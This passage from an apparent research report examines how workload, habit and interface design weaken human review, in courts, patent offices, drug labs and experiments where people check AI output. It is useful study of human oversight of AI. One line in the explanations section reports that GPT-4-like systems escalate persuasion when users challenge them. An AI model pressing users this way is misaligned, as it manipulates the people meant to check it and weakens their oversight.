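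The 12-minute average is consistent with the three-minute median. If nine reviews take three minutes each and a judge leaves a tenth application open for 93 minutes, the average is 12 minutes and the median is three. The study's own average was about 23 minutes, or about nine after the researchers removed 17 extreme cases. KSL NewsRadio mistakenly described the three-minute figure as an average. The judiciary would have to publish a median or the underlying times to show that the typical review is longer than the study found.

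The claim about inaccurate data is harder to assess because the judiciary's statement does not specify the errors. Some judges reported that the system logged them out during a review and they had to start again. If this restarted the clock, the recorded times would be too short, which would be a serious error. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, but they acknowledge that their version of the data probably would not show it.

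Other errors would make the reviews look longer than they were. For example, the clock keeps running if the judge takes a phone call, so the researchers treat each recorded time as the most a judge could have spent on the review. They acknowledge that they do not know how long a proper review should take. Their data end in January 2020, and practice may have changed since then.

### Heavy load or settled habit

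Utah has about half as many trial judges per person as the national average. A judge on call for warrants also approves arrests, issues protective orders, sets bail and handles first court appearances, often at night. Warrant applications rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 37 a day in 2019.

Yet the number of warrants alone does not explain the short reviews. The study's totals work out to about 15 applications a day in the district that includes Salt Lake City and fewer than one a day in the rural Seventh District, but the median approval took around 2 minutes and 50 seconds in both. Spending 12 minutes on every application would take about three hours a day in the Salt Lake City district, a heavy burden for one on-call judge with other duties. In the Seventh District, it would take less than ten minutes a day. Judges there may have been busy with other cases, or they may have learned the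 same three-minute routine as everyone else.

Electronic warrant systems are another possible cause. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the inconvenience of the old process discouraged officers from applying without good evidence. The rise in applications in Utah fits that argument, but officers also had more digital evidence to ask for, and in 2019 the state began to require warrants for data held by phone, email and search companies.

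Judges reviewed warrants quickly before the software existed. Vanduizend, Sutton and Carter (1985), in *Search Warrant Process*, studied seven American cities using court files, interviews and direct observation. They watched 84 warrant proceedings in 1980, when officers brought their papers to the judge in person. The median length was 2 minutes and 12 seconds, and about two-thirds ended within roughly two and a half minutes. The cities were not a representative sample, and a face-to-face hearing is different from reading on a screen, so the comparison does not establish that Utah's judges are more careful than their predecessors. The older figures do make it unlikely that electronic warrants created the habit of quick approval, though such warrants may have increased the number of applications that receive it.

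### Defence lawyers without enough hours

A defence lawyer is also a kind of reviewer, who should examine the evidence and check for mistakes by the police or prosecutors before a client pleads guilty. In the United States, people who cannot afford a lawyer have a right to one at public expense in any case where they could go to prison. Many of these lawyers are public defenders, who have limited control over how many cases they receive.

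In 1973 the National Advisory Commission on Criminal Justice Standards and Goals, a federally funded body, recommended that a public defender take no more than 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanours a year. At those limits, a lawyer working 2,080 hours a year would have about 14 hours for each felony, whether car theft or murder, or about five hours for each misdemeanour.

The National Public Defense Workload Study, which the RAND Corporation published in 2023 with the American Bar Association and other partners, set separate figures for different kinds of case. A panel of 33 experienced defence lawyers discussed over several rounds how much time each kind needs. Among their answers were these:

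| Type of case | Hours per case | Cases per lawyer per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Felony with a possible sentence of life without parole | 286 | 7 |
| Murder | 248 | 8 |
| Mid-level felony | 57 | 36 |
| Low-level felony | 35 | 59 |
| More serious misdemeanour | 22.3 | 93 |
| Less serious misdemeanour | 13.8 | 150 |

A lawyer who handles 150 low-level felonies a year, the old maximum, would need about 5,250 hours to meet the new standard. The hours per case rose partly because lawyers now have to examine body-camera video, phone records and forensic reports that did not exist in 1973.

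Practice can fall far short of either standard. A 2014 study of Missouri's public defenders compared the hours they recorded with the hours that a panel of lawyers thought necessary. For serious felonies other than murder and sex offences, the defenders spent about 9 hours per case, while the panel recommended about 47. For misdemeanours, they spent about 2 hours instead of about 12.

Such comparisons depend on the panel's judgement. Defence lawyers know the work best, but they also have an interest in smaller caseloads, and the panels did not measure how many wrongful convictions the extra hours would prevent. The effect of a heavy caseload is easier to judge from the tasks lawyers leave out. In a 2013 case about public defenders in Miami, who had each been handling around 400 felonies a year, the Florida Supreme Court described lawyers who were routinely unable to interview clients, investigate,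 question witnesses before trial or prepare arguments for a lighter sentence. They gave priority to clients in jail or facing the most serious charges. Many others received a plea offer at their first hearing from a lawyer who knew almost nothing about the case.

Court files would still show that these defendants had a lawyer. But a lawyer who has not investigated can seldom tell a client whether the prosecution's evidence is wrong, so this part of the defence is close to nominal. Giving priority to serious cases is a sensible way to use too little time, much like targeting the riskiest files in the invented benefits office. As a result, people facing minor charges may accept convictions that a few hours of work would have prevented.

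### A chemist who was too fast

Prosecutors in drug cases rely on laboratory tests to prove that a substance is an illegal drug. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at the Hinton State Laboratory Institute in Boston from 2003 to 2012, reported testing more than 500 samples a month, while her colleagues typically tested between 50 and 150. She reached that number partly by "dry labbing", which means identifying samples by their appearance and recording tests she had not done. She also admitted to contaminating samples so that they would test positive. In 2013 she pleaded guilty to charges including evidence tampering, perjury and obstruction of justice, and a judge sentenced her to three to five years in prison.

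Her numbers should have been a warning. If a careful chemist can test 150 samples a month, one who tests 500 has less than a third as much time for each. But the laboratory had a large backlog, so a chemist who reduced it looked exceptionally good, and a manager who judged staff by completed tests would have ranked her first.

The laboratory had several checks that could have stopped Dookhan. It required a second test by machine, usually run by a different chemist. But the first chemist prepared the vial for that test, so Dookhan could put a known drug in it and get the result she wanted. If the machine's result disagreed with hers, the sample came back to her. The second test was therefore much less independent than it appeared on the certificate. A blind re-test of the original evidence by someone else would have been harder to manipulate.

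Her colleagues noticed how fast she worked, and some told supervisors they were worried. A supervisor then examined her paperwork but did not re-test her samples. This check was very unlikely to expose her, because she was falsifying the paperwork. In 2011 the laboratory discovered that she had taken 90 samples from the evidence room without signing them out and had forged a colleague's initials in the log. Managers removed her from testing but did not inform prosecutors for months. After investigating the laboratory, the Massachusetts inspector general criticised its weak supervision, poor training and lack of outside accreditation in a 2014 report.

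Defence lawyers could have demanded a new test, but most of the defendants pleaded guilty without challenging the certificate. Each of these safeguards relied on an earlier one. The lawyers trusted the certificate, which was based on the second test, which used a sample that Dookhan had prepared.

In 2017 the state's highest court approved the dismissal of more than 21,000 drug cases that had depended on her work. Nobody knows how many of her results were false, and many of the samples probably were illegal drugs. Prosecutors gave up the cases because they could not, or did not want to, prove them again without her tests.

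It is also unclear how much the backlog contributed to Dookhan's misconduct. Her colleagues worked in the same laboratory under the same pressure, and the inspector general did not find that they had done the same. Pressure may have made managers more willing to accept her numbers, even if it does not explain why she lied. Court records can establish that a judge took 43 seconds or that a lawyer never interviewed a client, but not how many approvals were wrong. Finding out whether the workload was responsible requires comparing similar cases under different workloads.

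## Natural experiments on whether workload itself lowers scrutiny

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes conditions for some people but not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome researchers are studying. Researchers can then compare the two groups almost as if they had assigned the conditions at random. Courts would not deliberately overload half their judges for a study, but the actions of government agencies and budget officials, and deaths in office, have sometimes created much the same difference in workload.

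### A flood of immigration appeals

Richard Posner and John Gibbons, who both sat on US federal appeals courts, suspected that heavy caseloads had made those courts defer more to the trial judges whose decisions they review. The reversal rate had fallen as caseloads grew. But the mix of appeals had also changed. Prisoners, for example, were appealing much more often. If their cases were weaker than average, the reversal rate would have fallen even without any drop in scrutiny.

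*Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) avoided this problem by studying a sudden increase in work. In 2002 the US Justice Department sped up the Board of Immigration Appeals, its internal body for reviewing deportation cases. Tens of thousands of people who lost there took their cases to federal appeals courts. Because of geography, about three-quarters of these cases went to two courts, the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. Caseloads in those two courts rose by more than 40% but changed little in the other circuits.

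Huang counted reversals in civil appeals, such as contract, discrimination and copyright disputes. He avoided the immigration cases themselves because the Board was deciding them in a new way, so the appeals that reached the courts may have been stronger or weaker than before. The civil cases had nothing to do with deportation and came from trial courts that immigration cases bypass. They overlapped with immigration cases only at the appeals court, where both competed for the same judges and staff. If civil reversals fell in the two circuits flooded with immigration appeals and nowhere else, crowding would be the most likely reason.

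Before the surge, the Second Circuit reversed about 10% of civil appeals and the Ninth about 13%, counting partial reversals and cases sent back to the trial court. Three years into the surge, both rates were about four percentage points lower than Huang estimated they would have been without it. Three or four of every ten appeals that would once have succeeded now failed. Reversal rates in the nine comparison circuits stayed roughly flat. The fall was at least as large when he excluded appeals by people without lawyers, which the courts handle separately.

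Between 1996 and 1998, five of the Second Circuit's thirteen judgeships fell vacant, and the chief judge declared a "judicial emergency". Civil reversals dropped, then rebounded after the Senate filled four of the seats. Politics cannot easily explain both the drop and the rebound, because the departures and the new appointments each raised the share of Democratic appointees. A change in legal doctrine is also an unlikely explanation, because the judges would have had to adopt a new standard and abandon it within about two years.

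The study's data do not identify individual judges, so they cannot show what inside the court caused reversals to fall. Judges may have read less closely, or staff may have screened out more appeals before a judge saw them. Judge Ruggero Aldisert had also warned that some courts would affirm a ruling because reversing it takes a long, researched opinion, much as refusing a warrant in Utah takes more typing than approving one.

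They also don't show that the courts missed more errors. Huang points out that an appeals court's main advantage over a trial judge is time to reflect. A court short of that time might introduce new mistakes if it kept overruling trial judges as often as before, so some extra deference could be sensible. Someone who loses an appeal because of that deference is still worse off than a person with the same case in a less busy circuit, and has no way of knowing it.

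Courts may also differ in how they cope. *Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure* (2016), which studies the same surge, reports that the Second Circuit reversed fewer cases and took longer to decide them, while Ninth Circuit judges wrote fewer dissents. It attributes the difference to the Ninth Circuit's more flexible working culture. The evidence for lighter scrutiny is firmer for the Second Circuit than for the Ninth, because Huang found similar falls in reversals in both courts.

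### The same courts in a different database

*Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?* (Howell, 2026) repeated part of this analysis with two sets of records. In the administrative data that Huang used, civil reversals in the Second Circuit fell during the vacancies, recovered, and fell again during the surge. In CourtListener, a free online collection of court opinions, they stayed flat.

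The two sources cover different decisions. The administrative data include every appeal, whereas CourtListener has nearly all the opinions that courts publish as precedent but far fewer of the unpublished ones. Courts are more likely to publish an opinion when they reverse. Howell concludes that CourtListener is too noisy to reveal even a well-documented effect. Both sources could also be right if the Second Circuit kept up its scrutiny of the cases it thought important enough to publish and relaxed it in the rest. Either way, a researcher with only the published opinions would have seen no sign of a problem.

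The replication confirms Huang's pattern but is not independent evidence for it, because it uses the same records of the same event. Its lesson for other organisations is to keep records of every review. A company that saved only reviews with written comments would lose the routine approvals, where hurried reviewing is most likely to show.

Howell also tested whether adding judges makes reversals more common, using more than 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeals courts. Each new judgeship was associated with a rise of half a percentage point in the reversal rate, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 1.3. (A table in the paper gives the rise as 0.3 points, which also doesn't differ reliably from zero.) Only four of the courts both gained four or more seats at once and had usable records from before the change. The software's sorting of opinions into wins and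 losses differed from a human reader's about 14% of the time, and new judges may have affected the reversal rate because their views differed from their colleagues'. Howell treats the result as inconclusive, which seems right, so it shouldn't be cited as evidence that extra judges make no difference.

### Patent examiners who lose hours when they are promoted

A patent examiner must decide, among other things, whether an invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to someone in the field. American law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner must grant it unless they can set out a reason to refuse. An examiner who runs out of time to find one therefore approves the application by default.

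US patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. The Patent Office sets the time allowed according to the technical field and the examiner's grade, and each promotion cuts it by roughly 10 to 15%. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used 1.4 million applications to follow about 9,000 examiners through their careers. Supervisors assign applications within a technical field more or less at random, so newly promoted examiners get the same sort of work as before with less time to do it. Comparing examiners with their own earlier records also avoids the problem that lenient examiners might be more likely to reach senior grades.

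| Examiner's grade | Hours allowed for an application on artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since grade 7, all fields (percentage points) | The same rise, allowing for years of experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| 13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| 13, with partial authority to sign alone | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
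| 14 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

The patent office granted 68% of applications overall, so a rise of 11 to 19 percentage points is large. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as much time as those at grade 7, the office would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year.

Experience does not explain the pattern. Examiners who stayed at one grade for several years eventually granted fewer patents, perhaps because they became better at finding grounds for refusal, but their grant rate jumped when they were next promoted. At grade 14, where there are no further cuts in time, examiners with nine or more years in the grade had a grant rate about seven percentage points lower than that of new arrivals.

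Promoted examiners also seem to have searched less. A patent lists relevant earlier inventions and publications; the applicant supplies some and the examiner finds the rest. The examiner's share averaged about 55%, and it was four percentage points lower at grade 14 than at grade 7. They also relied less on obviousness as a ground for rejection. Obviousness takes the longest to establish because the examiner has to piece together several earlier sources and argue that combining them would have been obvious.

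The extra patents appear to be weaker than the rest. Owners have to pay to keep a patent in force, and they were 21 percentage points less likely to renew after four years if a grade-14 examiner had granted the patent rather than a grade-7 examiner. After eight years the gap was 42 points, which is too large for the extra grants alone to explain. If grade-14 examiners grant at least 68% of applications, and 19 points of that are extra, then at most 28% of their patents are extra. Even if owners renewed none of these, the renewal rate would fall by at most 28 points. Something else must differ between the patents that examiners grant early and late in their careers. Renewal also depends on commercial value, so owners may let a legally sound patent lapse because it isn't worth the fee.

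Another weakness is that senior examiners get less supervision as well as less time. The last two promotions in the table give examiners authority to sign off work alone, so they might grant more patents because nobody is checking. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which don't carry that authority. Frakes and Wasserman add that examiners cut back most on obviousness rejections, which is better explained by a shortage of time than by slacking.

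*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), a later study of drug patents, separated the effect of time from that of promotion more cleanly. In 2010 the Patent Office gave every examiner two more hours per application, whatever their grade. An indirect measure of the resulting patents' validity then rose. The study also used the exact dates of promotions. For patents on secondary features of a drug, such as its dosage or how patients take it, the estimated likelihood of validity fell by 10 points after a promotion and returned to its earlier level within a year. Patents on active ingredients, which are easier to check, showed no such fall.

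The recovery suggests that reviewers can partly adapt to having less time. An organisation that tests its reviewers just after raising their quotas may therefore overestimate the lasting harm. It may also be tempted to raise the quotas again once performance recovers, which is roughly what happens to patent examiners as successive promotions raise their quotas. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving examiners 50% more time would reduce the share of invalid secondary drug patents by 10 percentage points. They calculate that the savings on litigation alone would be about twice the cost of the extra hours.

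### Courts with too few judges, and courts with more

Yang (2016), in *Resource Constraints and the Criminal Justice System*, studied how vacant federal judgeships affect criminal cases. Places with many vacancies may differ from others in ways that also affect sentencing, so Yang used vacancies predicted from judges' deaths and pension eligibility dates, which have little to do with the cases waiting in a particular court.

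Prosecutors dismissed more cases during judicial vacancies. The defendants they did pursue were more likely to plead guilty and less likely to go to prison, which suggests that prosecutors offered better deals to avoid trials. But defendants held in custody before trial became more likely to go to prison. Yang estimated that, with a tenth of federal judgeships vacant, the country had about 1,000 fewer prison inmates a year than it would have had with a full bench.

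It is hard to say whether these outcomes were better or worse, because nobody knows which of the dismissed cases were sound or which of the guilty pleas were true. But a guilty plea removes the trial, where the defence could have tested the evidence. The study also shows that a shortage of reviewers changes which cases reach them. An organisation that looked only at the decisions of its remaining judges, or of the remaining people who review its AI's decisions, would miss the cases that colleagues had settled or dropped earlier to spare them the work.

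Most of this evidence concerns reviewers who lost time, but Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, studied judges whose workload was reduced. In 2012 the Israeli government wanted to know whether evening court hearings would be useful, so it appointed six senior registrars, who can decide smaller civil cases, to two of the country's six magistrates' court districts. Officials picked those districts because their main courthouses were in city centres, with parking, shops and security guards already on duty. The new registrars took over part of the work, and each existing judge's civil caseload fell by about 14%.

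The researchers drew a random sample of 2,085 small claims from 2011 and 2014 and excluded the new registrars' decisions from the analysis. People bring small claims to sue for modest sums without a lawyer. The courts in the two districts assign these cases to judges at random.

| Small claims | Two districts with new registrars, 2011 | The same districts, 2014 | Other four districts, 2011 | The same districts, 2014 |
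| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge decided the merits of the claim | 20% | 42% | 21% | 21% |
| Parties settled | 38% | 30% | 48% | 49% |
| Judge heard a witness | 55% | 67% | 58% | 56% |
| Average length of ruling (pages) | 1.42 | 2.48 | 1.62 | 1.50 |
| Claimant won in full | 9% | 26% | 11% | 10% |
| Average share of the claim recovered | 32% | 47% | 34% | 36% |

The judges apparently spent much of the extra time on their cases, although some economic theories of judging predict that they would take it as leisure. They had little reason to exaggerate their diligence, because they thought the government was testing evening hearings rather than the effect of lighter caseloads.

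The change in the judges' work is large enough to warrant some caution. A judge with 14% fewer cases has about 16% more time for each, yet these judges decided twice as many small claims on the merits and wrote rulings 75% longer. They may have moved time from other civil work into small claims, but something else may also have changed in the two districts between 2011 and 2014. The country has only six districts, which is too few to rule that out statistically. Some of the smaller results are also less certain. The increase in witnesses disappears when Engel and Weinshall control for differences between the cases, and the fall in settlements disappears under a stricter test that treats each district as a unit. They could not check whether the fuller decisions were more accurate, because only two of the sampled cases were appealed.

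More time helped claimants in Israel and hurt applicants at the Patent Office. In both cases, reviewers who were short of time tended towards the outcome that took less work, which was granting the patent for an examiner and a settlement or summary ruling for an Israeli judge. The appeals judges in the flooded circuits could save effort by leaving the trial court's decision alone. Time pressure should therefore favour approval where software makes it easier to approve an AI system's output, but it might produce too many refusals where refusing is easier.

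### Quiet courts that behaved like busy ones

The political scientist Milton Heumann found much less evidence that caseloads matter. Lawyers often explain plea bargaining by saying that courts have too many cases to try, so prosecutors trade lighter punishment for guilty pleas. Heumann compared busy and quiet criminal courts in Connecticut, using records going back to the nineteenth century, and found that trials were rare in both. If case pressure had been the main reason for plea bargaining, the quiet courts should have tried a much larger share of their cases.

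His explanation was that everyone who regularly worked in the courts had reasons to prefer a plea. Many defendants had no promising defence, and a deal spared both sides the risk of losing at trial. New prosecutors and defence lawyers often arrived expecting to fight cases in court, then learned from colleagues that this was not the usual practice. Such a habit can persist without a backlog, which would also fit the rural judges in Utah, who approved warrants in under three minutes although they received few applications.

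Heumann's comparison is also imperfect, because busy and quiet courts may handle different crimes, and lawyers who move between them may bring the customs of the busy courts to the quiet ones. Even so, the finding casts serious doubt on the idea that a shorter queue alone would make review thorough.

The two bodies of evidence may be compatible, because Heumann asked why trials were rare, while Huang asked what happened when a court suddenly became busier. Habit and shared interest could set the usual level of scrutiny, and workload could then move it up or down. Even before the surge, the Second Circuit left about nine in ten civil rulings undisturbed, no doubt in many cases because the appeal deserved to fail. The surge explains only the four-point increase that followed.

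It may also matter who makes the decision. A prosecutor and a defendant must agree to a plea bargain, and a judge must accept it. If all three would rather avoid a trial, giving the judge more time will not produce one. A patent examiner or an Israeli small-claims judge can be more thorough without anyone else having to change. By this reasoning, a lighter load should help most where reviewers want to check properly and have the power to do so, and least where the reviewer, the reviewer's manager and the person waiting for the decision all benefit from quick approval.

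A third possibility is that heavy workloads create habits that outlast them. The available evidence is mildly encouraging, since reversals in the Second Circuit recovered soon after new judges arrived and Israeli judges changed their practice within two years. But the Second Circuit's vacancies lasted only about two years, and a court that had rushed its cases for a generation might respond differently. Testing this would require measuring how often the same reviewers catch errors during a long period of overload and again after the load falls.

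### Clearing a backlog by reviewing less

The surge of immigration cases began with an attempt to relieve an overloaded review step. In February 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to clear a backlog of some 56,000 cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals. Until then, three members had normally decided each appeal. That March, the Board extended a "streamlined" process to most of its cases, which let a single member decide an appeal and uphold a deportation order without giving reasons.

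The Board doubled its output almost immediately. More than half of its decisions were now unexplained orders, and a larger share than before upheld deportation. Huang recounts that the people who lost then appealed to the federal courts at a much higher rate, which none of the officials responsible seems to have expected. Much of the Board's work had moved to other judges, and some of the burden fell on people with civil appeals who had never dealt with the Board. The reform would still have looked like a success to anyone who counted only the Board's finished cases.

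The federal courts then shortened their own procedures too. In October 2005 the Second Circuit, which had traditionally offered oral argument in nearly every case, began to decide most asylum and deportation appeals without it. Jon Newman, a former chief judge of that court, reluctantly proposed a different remedy, a special court for immigration appeals that would borrow more or fewer judges from the circuits as the caseload rose and fell. This would have moved judges to where the cases were but taken them away from other work, so Huang suggests that the busiest circuits should lend the fewest.

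In February 2026 the Justice Department returned to the Board's procedures with a rule under which the Board would fully review only the appeals it chose to take. In the others, the immigration judge's decision would stand. This is in one respect more transparent than the 2002 reform, under which a single member's unexplained approval looked like a completed review. A person whose appeal the Board declined would at least know that nobody had examined it in full.

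Selective review can make sense if the Board picks the right cases, since its members would have more time for each. But somebody would still have to look at every appeal to choose which to accept. If members made that choice in a few minutes, most people's only review would be as hurried as before. Those whose appeals the Board declined might also turn to the federal courts, as people did after 2002. The Board could check its choices by fully reviewing a random sample of the appeals it had meant to decline and counting how many succeeded.

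## Controlled experiments on people checking AI output

Court and patent records seldom show whether a particular approval was wrong. In an experiment, researchers know the right answers, so they can count the errors a reviewer misses. They can also change one condition while holding the others steady. Recent experiments mostly vary the AI system's accuracy, the reasons it gives or the reviewer's pay. Far fewer vary the amount of work, so there is the least evidence on how workload affects review, which is what matters most to an overloaded office.

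### Less time and more items

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, people with the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

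The second experiment added time pressure. An accurate assistant restored some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, while a faulty one made them less accurate with or without the pressure. People with plenty of time also accepted wrong answers, which counts against the idea that workload is the main cause of poor checking. But these participants were asking for help with puzzles, and nobody had made them responsible for checking the assistant's work.

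In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues used logic puzzles to study several ways of presenting an AI's help to people working under deadlines. Time pressure changed which kind of help was most useful. An office therefore can't assume that a review screen tested without a deadline will work as well under one.

There is less evidence on how the number of items affects checking. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI model's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of answer the AI was likely to misjudge, or concentrating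 on borderline cases. No comparison group had more time or fewer answers, so the workshops do not show how many errors people missed because of the load.

Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied alert fatigue by analysing how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to automatic reminders in hospital software. The clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received in the same visit, and repeated reminders also lowered acceptance. Workload had no clear effect. The data are observational, and ignoring a reminder is easier than acting on it, whereas approving an AI agent's request is usually easier than refusing it. Still, the results suggest that an organisation might reduce fatigue by cutting repetitive requests, even if total workload stays the same.

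Mitchell and colleagues cite four sources for approval fatigue among people supervising AI agents: an Anthropic engineering post, a working paper, an online encyclopedia with no named author, and a study of boredom among people supervising unmanned vehicles. The effect is plausible, but these sources are weak support for a claim about how quickly attention declines.

### Errors that pass the automatic checks

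People can miss errors even when they choose how long to spend checking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the check did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions, and participants decided when to move on.

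They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study had usable results. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent defect (of 71) |
| --- | --- |
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
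| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two without passing through all these stages.)

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Almost all participants did some checking, but many never tried a test that could have revealed the error. Requiring reviewers to run one more check would do little to help those who don't know what to look for.

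Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This does not prove that more time led to more catches, since fixing a defect also takes time. Skill probably mattered, as beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Previous experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

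After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result fits Rasmussen's preference for showing people where the boundary of safe work lies. A visible failure may make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though just six people worked in that order.

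### Errors that are rare

In the best-known experiment on rare errors, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, somewhat like screening baggage (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005). People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff argued in 2007 that many such misses were hasty key presses, because the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their answers. Wolfe and colleagues then found that the effect persisted in simulated baggage searches even when people could make corrections.

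Part of the increase may be sensible. Suppose a reviewer sees something slightly suspicious in a file. Let *p* be the share of files that are wrong, *F* the cost of rejecting a good file and *M* the cost of passing a bad one. To keep the total cost as low as possible, the reviewer should reject the file only if the suspicious sign is more common in bad files than in good ones by a factor of at least

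((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*F* / *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the factor is 1 when half the files are wrong and 99 when 1% are, so a careful reviewer would let more doubtful files through when errors are rare. But if passing a bad file is 99 times as bad as rejecting a good one, the factor at 1% is also 1, and the reviewer should reject as readily as when half the files are wrong. Missing a bomb is so much worse than a false alarm that an airport screener who becomes more lenient because bombs are rare is making a serious mistake.

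### Better and worse AI

More accurate AI can make final decisions worse if people stop using their own judgement. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, spent less time on each résumé, and were more likely to select the AI's choice automatically. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

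Experts do not always defer to AI, however. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared three ways of advising physicians about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the AI recommended a specific treatment, 56% of the physicians' decisions were optimal, although always following the recommendation would have produced only about 32%. The recommendation may have helped by giving them something specific to argue against, but their advantage over physicians without AI was not statistically significant.

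People can also trust an AI system too little. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, researchers described fact-checkers who saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone, because they sometimes overrode it. An override is therefore not reliable evidence of careful review.

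### AI that gives its reasons

Explanations might help a reviewer spot a bad recommendation, or they might make it more convincing. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested this on the screening of entries for a real global health competition at MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, made 3,002 decisions on 48 entries. They worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the entry, or with the recommendation and written reasons for it.

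Evaluators who saw a recommendation were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with it than those who decided without AI. The effect was strongest when the AI advised rejection. An earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), reports that written reasons increased agreement by another 12 points on criteria requiring personal judgement, but made no significant difference on factual ones. Experts were as susceptible as non-experts. Mouse tracking showed that evaluators who clicked more on the AI's factual grounds for rejection overrode it more often, especially when they also saw its written reasons. They may have clicked more because they already had doubts.

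Lane and colleagues compared the decisions with in-depth expert evaluations and found that both groups with AI did better than the group without it, so following the AI was not a mistake on average. The written reasons increased agreement with the AI without improving decision quality, which makes them harder to defend. In a pass-or-reject decision, each extra agreement either corrects an evaluator's mistake or creates one. If overall accuracy did not change, about half of the extra agreements must have been with wrong recommendations.

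A later, more critical version of the paper found that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons, according to Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. Evaluators who saw reasons rejected more entries that the expert panel thought should have advanced. The two versions differ on whether these evaluators did better than those with no AI, but in both, adding reasons did not improve on the recommendation alone. The panel's judgments were themselves opinions, since it could not know which projects would eventually succeed.

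An eye-tracking experiment in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) suggests how explanations might weaken checking. Users liked the explanations, but looked at them instead of at the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. They did not, however, accept significantly more of the advice.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with explanations raising the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference. The gain is therefore little reassurance to an organisation that relies on reviewers to catch the AI's mistakes. People were less likely to override wrong advice when it was split into separate recommendations for each type of data.

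Giving reviewers evidence and leaving the conclusion to them may be safer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people judging whether statements are accurate, and found no sign of over-reliance when the AI supplied only search results and evidence. Asking the AI to defend its answer may be riskier. Hila Lifshitz, a co-author of *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, told MIT Sloan that systems like GPT-4 escalate their persuasion when a user challenges them.

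Reviewers can also decide first and see the AI's answer afterwards. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with other designs that forced people to think before accepting advice. People accepted less wrong advice with these designs than when they were simply shown an explanation, which supports the result from the simulated welfare office. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an organisation that chooses its review software by user satisfaction could easily choose a less effective one.

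### Paying people to be right

Paying people for accuracy seems to help a little. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could answer a question or admit that they didn't know. AI advice sharply reduced the number who admitted it, even when the advice was wrong. Paying participants for accuracy made them more willing to override the AI, but it did not restore their willingness to admit uncertainty. Reviewers should usually pass cases they are unsure about to someone else, but they may no longer feel unsure after reading a confident recommendation.

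In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a bonus for correct judgements did not improve overall accuracy. People did somewhat better on the harder items, though the result was barely significant. Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined payment for each correct answer with feedback. Participants' accuracy rose, but a faulty assistant still reduced it.

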